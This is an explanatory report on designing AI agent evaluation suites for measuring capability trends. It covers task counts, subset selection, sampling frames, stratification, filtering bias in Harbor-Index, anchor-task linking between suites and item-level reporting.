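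Hardy and colleagues also tested directly how much using fewer tasks changes the model ranking. They drew a few tasks at random from each of the nine benchmarks, ranked the models on those tasks and compared the result with the full ranking. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

| Tasks per benchmark | Mean rank correlation with full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in rank |
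|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 7.2 places |
| 10 | 0.89 | 76% | 5.1 places |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 4.1 places |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 2.4 places |

Fifteen tasks per benchmark cost about 82% less than the full set. This supports the prediction of diminishing returns. However, the correlations between sample and full-set results overstate how well a small sample would predict a ranking on new tasks, because each sample is part of the full set. Even if all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, scores on a random half of a benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.71 with scores on the whole. A correlation of 0.98 still leaves models an average of 2.4 places from their position in the full ranking, which matters when comparing models with similar ranks.

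### Choosing a small subset

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of tasks by choosing them carefully. One of the best-known methods, tinyBenchmarks, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, works as follows:

1. Collect the results of many existing models on the full benchmark.
2. Fit an item-response model to these results to get a profile of each question.
3. Group questions with similar profiles and keep the one nearest the centre of each group.
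4. Test a new model on those questions only, and predict its score on the full benchmark.

The method needs about 100 questions per benchmark, but it also needs results from around 296 earlier models, according to *MINCE* (2026), which proposes a rival method. In that paper's tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the method's predicted scores were off by 0.1 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. An average error would hide this range, which matters to someone using the method on one new model.

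Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the smallest gap at which a subset of a benchmark's questions ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, that gap was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 points for a random selection. With 500 questions, it was two points for both. Across the three larger benchmarks they studied, random selection caught up at around 250 questions.

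Similar models were the hardest to rank. Among 32 models with eight billion parameters, about half the pairs were no more than five points apart on a harder version of MMLU, and none of the methods could reliably rank those pairs with 25 questions. Choosing questions carefully is therefore useful for a quick, rough comparison, but the number of questions matters more when models have similar scores.

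Yauney and colleagues split existing models at random into one group for choosing the questions and another for testing the choice, so their results do not show whether a subset still works for later models. *Scales++* (2025), another rival method, calls it a "fragile assumption" that new models will fail on the same questions as old ones, and instead selects questions by the mental skills they require. For each of 27 models, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used results from models released earlier and one, five or ten of the model's own benchmark scores to predict the rest. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than data from additional old models did. The study predicted scores on whole benchmarks, so it does not establish how few tasks within a benchmark are enough.

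The most direct test for agents is *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers Terminal-Bench and seven of the HAL benchmarks. The median cost of running one agent on the HAL benchmarks is about $800, so using fewer tasks would save a significant amount. Ndzomga keeps only the most informative tasks, those with a pass rate between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven of these eight benchmarks that had enough tasks in that range.

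Rankings on the reduced sets agreed well with the full rankings, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents submitted later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. Choosing the best method after seeing the results raises these figures, as does the overlap between each subset and the full benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.91.

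Ndzomga's rule helped most on some of the smaller sets. On CORE-Bench Hard, with about 14 tasks, it gave a correlation of 0.90, while random selections averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.91. On Terminal-Bench, with 39 tasks, the rule and random selection both averaged 0.98. The rule was clearly better than random selection on Online-Mind2Web, with 86 tasks, so the number of tasks doesn't fully explain where it helped. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks had pass rates in the right range.

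Predicting scores was much harder than predicting ranks. When the method had data from other agents with the same scaffolds, predictions from the best subsets explained 90% of the variance in full-benchmark scores. This fell to 71% for agents submitted later and 65% for agents with new scaffolds. A trend depends on how far apart successive models' scores are, not just on their order, so a subset that is accurate enough for a leaderboard may not be accurate enough to estimate a growth rate.

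The selected tasks also go out of date. Ndzomga tested later submissions over only three and a half months, and warns that a large jump in capability can make a selection obsolete. With β at 0.6 and METR's doubling time of 131 days, a year of progress would raise leading models' pass rates on the selected tasks from 30–70% to roughly 70–93%. Nearly every task would then be outside the range used to select it.

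### Why the counts change as models improve

Task counts have the same problem as selected subsets, because both rely on results from past models. Hardy and colleagues found that removing any one model from the HAL data left the models' share of the variance between 2.8% and 3.6%. So no single model determines the estimate, but a future leaderboard will differ from HAL in more than one model. If it contains only frontier models of similar ability, the variance between models (σ²_M) will be smaller and the old task counts will be too low.

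In the invented leaderboard, halving the standard deviation of the agents' abilities cuts their variance to a quarter, so a reliability of 0.8 takes about 290 tasks instead of 73, and 0.9 takes 660 instead of 165. Saturation also increases the number of tasks needed. Measuring the ability of a model that passes 95% of the tasks takes more than five times as many tasks as measuring one that passes half of them with the same precision.

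A growth rate, however, is easier to estimate when models released at the same time are similar, because they lie closer to the trend line. In the example with ten models over two years, halving σ_u to 0.2 reduces the number of tasks needed for a standard error of 20% from about 290 to 46. A standard error of 15%, impossible at the original σ_u, would take about 105 tasks. As frontier models become more alike, the same suite can therefore become worse at ranking them but better at measuring how fast they are improving, as long as it still has enough tasks that they sometimes fail.

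## How to choose the tasks in a suite

Those task counts are based on the assumption that tasks are drawn at random from the kind of work a claim is about. Random sampling needs a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be drawn, such as the register of voters a pollster uses. Nobody has a list of all software tasks, let alone one that records how often each comes up. Most suites are therefore convenience samples, made up of whatever tasks their developers could write, borrow or buy.

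*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling and only 17.1% used any random or stratified sampling. One of its examples is reusing questions from AIME, the American mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on these questions may do worse with awkward numbers. METR similarly said that its January update highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

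### Drawing from real work

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 task requirements in 923 occupations, is the nearest thing to a sampling frame for work in general. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started from this list and kept 2,131 tasks that people do on a computer. But an AI can't attempt the entries as written, because they are only descriptions. If an evaluator drew one at random, somebody would still have to invent the files, the instructions and the scoring program, and those choices largely determine how hard the task is.

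Even a partial list can show what a suite leaves out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched existing agent benchmarks to lists of work domains and skills. Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the skills but only 56.5% of the domains.

Another option is to collect finished jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this for *Remote Labor Index*, using Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. They started from its 64 categories of work and removed those they could not test fairly, such as local photography, which is physical work, and search-engine optimisation, which is slow to show results. They advertised a job in each of the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of past work from the freelancers they hired, paying $41 per project on average. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, filtered them heavily, and added some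 work from elsewhere. The final suite has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories.

This gives the index a stated pool, which most suites lack. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and project lengths match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But the projects were not drawn at random, because freelancers decided which past work to offer and may have favoured jobs they were proud of or free to sell. A random draw would select jobs at random from a list of completed ones and record how many of the owners refused.

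Designers who sample real work also give up control over how hard the tasks are. When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. If the projects were equally hard, 230 of them at that pass rate would provide as much information about a model's ability as 22 tasks that the model had an even chance of completing. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had people compare two AI systems' work on the same project. These comparisons can show progress before either system meets the professional standard.

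*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, notes that the difficulty of expert-written tasks is easy to control, but that these tasks may leave out some conditions of real delegation.

### Strata and families

Stratified sampling divides the possible tasks into groups, or strata, and fixes how many come from each. It helps most when tasks in different strata differ greatly in difficulty. Task lengths in METR's suite span about 16 doublings. If lengths were spread evenly over that range and the slope β were 0.6, length would contribute a variance of about 7.7 to difficulty on the log-odds scale. By Moss's estimate, the variance in difficulty among tasks of the same length is only about 1.8. Fixing the number of tasks per doubling would therefore remove about four fifths of the variance in average difficulty between suites.

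The gain is smaller for a time horizon, because the fitted curve already adjusts for task length. The main benefit there is that the suite is guaranteed to have enough tasks at the lengths that matter for a particular model.

Stratifying by domain also requires weights. Suppose 40% of the work of interest is software and 60% is other office work, but 80 of a suite's 100 tasks are software. A model family improves from 50% to 80% on the software tasks and from 10% to 20% on the other tasks. The plain average rises by 26 points, from 42% to 68%. Weighting the two domains by their shares of the work gives a rise of 18 points, from 26% to 44%.

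The weighted score is less precise, because it relies heavily on the 20 office tasks. If results vary equally within both domains, its variance is proportional to

0.4²/80 + 0.6²/20 = 0.02

which is what 50 well-allocated tasks would give. An evaluator who decided on the weights before writing the tasks could have had the full value of 100. And no weighting can make up for a domain with no tasks at all.

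The number of tasks in each family should also be limited. If the results of any two tasks in a family have a correlation of 0.5, a family of three tasks gives as much information as 1.5 independent tasks, and a family of 20 gives only as much as 1.9. The 17 extra tasks add less information than half an independent task would, so an evaluator would do better to start new families.

When the task families already exist, an average has the least error if each task is weighted in proportion to 1/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the size of its family and r is the correlation between tasks in that family. METR weights each task by 1/√k, which matches this formula for a family of three if r is about 0.37, and for a family of 20 if r is about 0.18. If r is 0.5, METR's rule gives the largest families more influence than the formula does, though much less than they would have if every task were weighted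 equally.

### Giving each model the most informative tasks

An evaluator could match the precision of METR's suite with about 60% fewer runs by giving a mid-range model only tasks it has a 50% chance of passing. This estimate does not account for differences between tasks.

Adaptive testing tries to achieve this separately for each model:

1. Estimate every task's difficulty from the results of earlier models.
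2. Give the new model a task of middling difficulty.
3. Update the estimate of its ability, and choose the task that would be most informative at that level.
4. Stop when the estimate is precise enough.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the method to question-and-answer benchmarks that each have between 627 and 5,600 usable questions. METR's suite has an average of only 14 tasks per doubling of task length, so an adaptive test would soon run out of suitable ones.

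Adaptive testing is also less reliable for measuring trends because strong and weak models attempt different tasks, so any error in the estimated difficulty gap between easy and hard tasks directly biases the measured growth.

### Keeping the tasks that models fail: Harbor-Index

Many developers look for tasks that current models can't do. Harbor-Index, a suite of 82 agent tasks, is one example. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* how they reduced a large pool to this set.

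| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Pool from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Keep tasks that leading models mostly fail | 1,311 |
| AI audit for faulty tasks | 307 |
| Human review | More than 110 |
| Selection by three senior reviewers | 100 |
| Repair, dropping tasks that stay broken or become too easy | 82 |

In the first round of filtering, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 18 attempts per task. A task was kept if at most six of those attempts succeeded.

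The audits are the strongest part of this design, because models' scores can't distinguish a broken task from a very hard one. *Harbor-Index*, Terminal-Bench's announcement of the suite, reports that human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one source benchmark, the software never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. If such tasks had stayed in the suite, no future model could have passed them, and the trend would have flattened below 100% even if models kept improving.

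The reviewers also spread the tasks over 29 benchmarks so that a few large ones would not dominate. A full run with a leading model costs at most a few hundred dollars. The best result was 28.0% (23 of the 82 tasks), from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with a standard error of about five percentage points. In the announcement, the same system scored 25.6% (two tasks fewer).

The first cut removed four fifths of the pool because leading models passed those tasks more than a third of the time. Score levels on the remaining tasks therefore depend on the filter as well as the models, so they cannot be used to estimate how much agent work AI can do.

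The filter also lets in some tasks by luck. A task with a true success rate of 50% has about a one-in-eight chance of six or fewer successes in 18 independent attempts. If such a task gets in, a new model will tend to pass it more often than the old models did, even if the new model is no better. Running the old models again removes this part of the error.

Fresh runs do not remove the model-by-task interaction. Suppose Models A and B are equally able, and an evaluator keeps tasks that are hard for A. In the pooled variance estimates from Hardy and colleagues, task difficulty within a benchmark has a variance of 5.81 and the interaction has a variance of 0.77. On average, 0.77/(5.81 + 0.77), or 12%, of the extra difficulty is specific to A. If the kept tasks are 3 log-odds harder than average for A, B will score about 0.35 log-odds higher than A. If the trend is 1.06 log-odds a year, this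 gap looks like four months of progress.

Filtering with several models, as Harbor-Index does, reduces the problem. If the evaluator selects tasks on the average of three models with unrelated weaknesses, the gap falls to about 0.13 log-odds, or six weeks of apparent progress.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three filter models, and Shi and colleagues later scored it on the finished suite. It got 13.4% in its own scaffold and 11.0% in a general one, while six models from other developers, none of them used in the filter, scored between 2.4% and 9.8%. Gemini led those six even though the filter put it at a disadvantage, so its true advantage over them is probably larger than the scores show. Comparisons between Gemini and the newer GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 are less clear, because those two may share the weaknesses of the GPT and Claude models used in the filter.

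Harbor-Index's time limits also depend on current models. The developers usually set each limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times the run time of the fastest model tested, so some later gains in score may come from models working faster.

### Keeping the tasks that separate models

Other developers keep the tasks that best distinguish strong models from weak ones. When the models come from different years, the strong ones are mostly newer, so this rule favours tasks on which progress has been unusually fast.

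The earlier example of ten models over two years shows the likely size of the distortion. The average gain was 1.06 log-odds a year. Suppose an analyst measures the rate of improvement on each task and keeps the faster half. The table shows the gain on the kept tasks for two values of σ_c, the true spread in rates of improvement.

| σ_c | All tasks | Kept tasks, same ten models | Kept tasks, future models |
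|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.91 | 1.18 |

On the results used to select the tasks, growth appears almost twice as fast as it really was, mostly because chance made progress on some tasks look fast. This chance effect disappears with future models, but growth still appears 11 to 38% faster than it is as long as models keep improving faster on the selected tasks than on the rest. A true doubling time of 207 days would then appear to be 150 to 186 days. Later the bias can reverse, because models master the selected tasks sooner and the suite saturates early.

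An evaluator can avoid most of this artefact by using one set of models to choose the tasks and other models to estimate the trend. However, only a selection rule that ignores rates of improvement removes the lasting part. Choosing tasks by how long humans take to complete them is safer because it does not depend on AI results.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

For a claim about agent work in general, drawing tasks from several benchmarks is better than drawing them all from one. Hardy and colleagues project that the reliability of a model ranking would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread over HAL's nine benchmarks.

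The reason is that a model's strength on one benchmark does not average out within that benchmark. With B benchmarks, N tasks in total and one scaffold per model, the formula is

Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA + (σ²_MB + σ²_MBA)/B + (σ²_MT + σ²_e)/N)

Here σ²_MB is the variance in models' strength on particular benchmarks, and σ²_MBA is the variance in how well a model fits its scaffold on a particular benchmark. If the total number of tasks is fixed, increasing B shrinks the third term in the denominator and does not change the others. The next table applies the pooled HAL components to 126 tasks.

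| Benchmarks | Tasks from each | Reliability of model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few benchmarks. After that, the main limit on reliability is variation in how well each model suits each scaffold (σ²_MA). Running seven tasks from each of nine benchmarks in two scaffolds takes the same 126 runs per model and gives a reliability of about 0.80.

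Hardy and colleagues also estimated that running the full set of nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000, and that a balanced selection could match its reliability for about $19,000, a saving of 60%. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, a saving of 83%, but with a lower reliability of about 0.71.

These projections assume that the benchmarks are interchangeable draws from a wider population, that they are about equally informative, and that every model attempts all of them. They also assume that setting up another benchmark costs nothing. The HAL benchmarks are not equally informative, since removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark did.

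Shi and colleagues' larger evaluation suggests that many benchmarks are redundant. They chose 12 of their 54 benchmarks, and each of the others had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. Rankings of the models on three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark had an average correlation of 0.92 with rankings on the full benchmark, but only 0.75 for CyberGym, a varied set of cybersecurity tasks. The models were easy to rank because they ranged from GPT-5-nano to frontier models. Still, the results support choosing varied benchmarks over taking many tasks from each.

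Hardy and colleagues checked their rankings against four outside benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Their adjusted estimates of model ability had an average τ of 0.79, which means about 89% of pairs were in the same order. A plain average of HAL scores had a τ of 0.46, which means 73% were.

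This evidence is encouraging but limited. Three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models and the other covered 20, and the 95% interval for the difference included or reached zero in all four. The check supports adjusting for tasks and scaffolds, but it does not test whether pooling benchmarks beats using a single one, because both methods pooled several.

Pooling benchmarks should reduce the error in a trend that arises because benchmarks improve at different rates. *AI Cartography* found that the gain from a larger model on one benchmark typically differs from the average gain by about half of that average. If growth over time varied as much, pooling nine independent benchmarks would cut the error from about a half to about a sixth of the average growth. Real benchmarks overlap, so the reduction would be smaller.

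### Linking an old suite to a new one

Tasks stop being useful before a long trend ends, so the evaluator has to connect results from different suites. Anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in both the old suite and the new one, make this possible.

Suppose Model A scored 60% on an old suite, and the newer Model B scored 50% on the suite that replaced it. The two suites share four tasks, which both models attempted many times.

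| Shared task | Model A | Model B | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 2.23 |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 0.41 |

The average gain is 1.32 log-odds, so B is the better model despite its lower score. If we treat the tasks within each suite as equally hard, A's 60% on the old suite is 0.41 log-odds above B's 50% on the new one. The new suite is therefore harder by 1.32 + 0.41, or 1.73 log-odds, and B would score about 85% on the old one.

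But the four gains vary with a standard deviation of 0.75, which gives the average a standard error of 0.37. With only four anchors, the 95% interval for B's gain runs from 0.1 to 2.5 log-odds. With β at 0.6, the time horizon could have doubled from 0.2 to 4.2 times. The next table shows how the standard error falls with more anchors, if the spread of their gains stays the same.

| Shared tasks | Standard error (log-odds) | In doublings of the time horizon | As a share of a year's growth |
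|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 115 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 7% |

Any error in linking a new suite to the old one through shared anchor tasks shifts every model measured on the new suite in the same direction. Adding a hundred new tasks that only the newer models attempt would not reduce this error. Each later change of suite adds another linking error, and four changes with 25 anchors each would produce a combined standard error of 0.30 log-odds.

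METR's January update kept 155 tasks but changed the definitions of 40 of them, which leaves 115 possible anchors. Many of those carry little information about growth, because a task that one model always passes or always fails cannot show how far apart two models are. The best anchors are tasks whose length falls between the two models' horizons. For GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, these would be tasks of about half an hour, which GPT-4 should pass about 13% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 87%.

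Models tested on more than one suite can also link those suites. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses such models to put 40 measures from 2024 to 2026 on one scale. GPT-4o from May 2024, for example, has scores on 17 of the measures. The method assumes that a model's ability stays fixed, so the analysis treats updated versions as separate models. It also requires old models to remain available, and METR could not rerun some of those it had tested earlier.

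Linking two tests through models that took both can require many models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope that converts gaps between models on one test into gaps on the other was 0.98 on the log-odds scale but 1.31 on raw scores. The paper estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one slope would take 23 to 31 shared models. It recommends choosing shared models or tasks in advance, from across the previous range of scores.

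Anchors can also drift. If developers train on an anchor task, it becomes easier for new models without a matching improvement in their general ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, tested whether its anchor benchmarks behaved consistently for models from different years, and flagged six of the nine it could test as inconsistent. An evaluator should therefore compare the gain on each anchor with the gains on the others before relying on the link. This requires more than two or three anchors.

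### Spare tasks and private tasks

A suite for tracking progress needs tasks that are too hard for today's models. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons double about 5.6 times in two years. Covering that growth with 14 tasks per doubling would take about 78 such tasks. If the leading horizon is now 16 hours, the longest of them would take a person about 760 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work.

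Timing several people on each of those tasks would be extremely expensive. The evaluator still has to confirm that each task is possible, since no current model can pass it. The evaluator should also choose spare tasks to match the planned mix of lengths and domains, rather than guess which skills are about to improve.

Keeping tasks private helps prevent models from being trained on them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and use the other ten for demonstration. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults or judge how well they represent the work.

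Choosing the public tasks at random would make them more useful, because any systematic gap between public and private results would then suggest that models had seen the public ones. METR's public set includes all of RE-Bench, so when Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell with the public tasks excluded, it was hard to tell whether the model had done better on them through memorisation or through skill at optimisation.

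### What a trend report should publish

Readers can check how far a trend depends on its tasks only if they have every model's result on every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing these results should be standard practice, and points out that every benchmark run already generates them. METR publishes its runs, which made most of the reanalyses of its trend possible. Evaluators can release results without exposing private tasks by listing each task under a code, with its length, domain and source.

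The release should also give each task's family so readers can try other groupings. Someone who thinks the five RE-Bench tasks all measure one skill could then treat them as a single family. The report should describe the original pool and state how many tasks were removed at each stage and which models' results influenced the selection.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Error bars for a trend require a joint bootstrap, which resamples families, tasks and runs, as METR does for a single model, but uses the same draw of tasks for every model. After each draw, the analyst recalculates all the scores and any link between suites, then refits the trend. The spread of the resulting slopes gives an interval for the growth rate, and the same draws give one for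 any change in that rate. The report should state that the models share each draw of tasks.

The final item is the trend recalculated with each group of tasks left out in turn. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) shows why such results matter. It compares 16 methods for finding the cause of a software failure on 11 systems. When one published method's average lead over another was larger than the spread of that lead across systems, the lead held on every system in 14 of 15 cases. When the lead was smaller than the spread, it reversed on at least one system in six of eight cases. None of the 23 papers examined in the study had released the case-by-case outputs needed to check this.

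For a time-horizon trend, the groups would be domains, source collections and bands of task length. If leaving out cybersecurity changes the doubling time from 130 days to 180, while leaving out any other group changes it by less than ten days, readers know to examine the cybersecurity tasks. The evaluator should repeat the calculation for each new model, because a group that hardly affects the result for one generation of models can affect it greatly for the next, as RE-Bench did.
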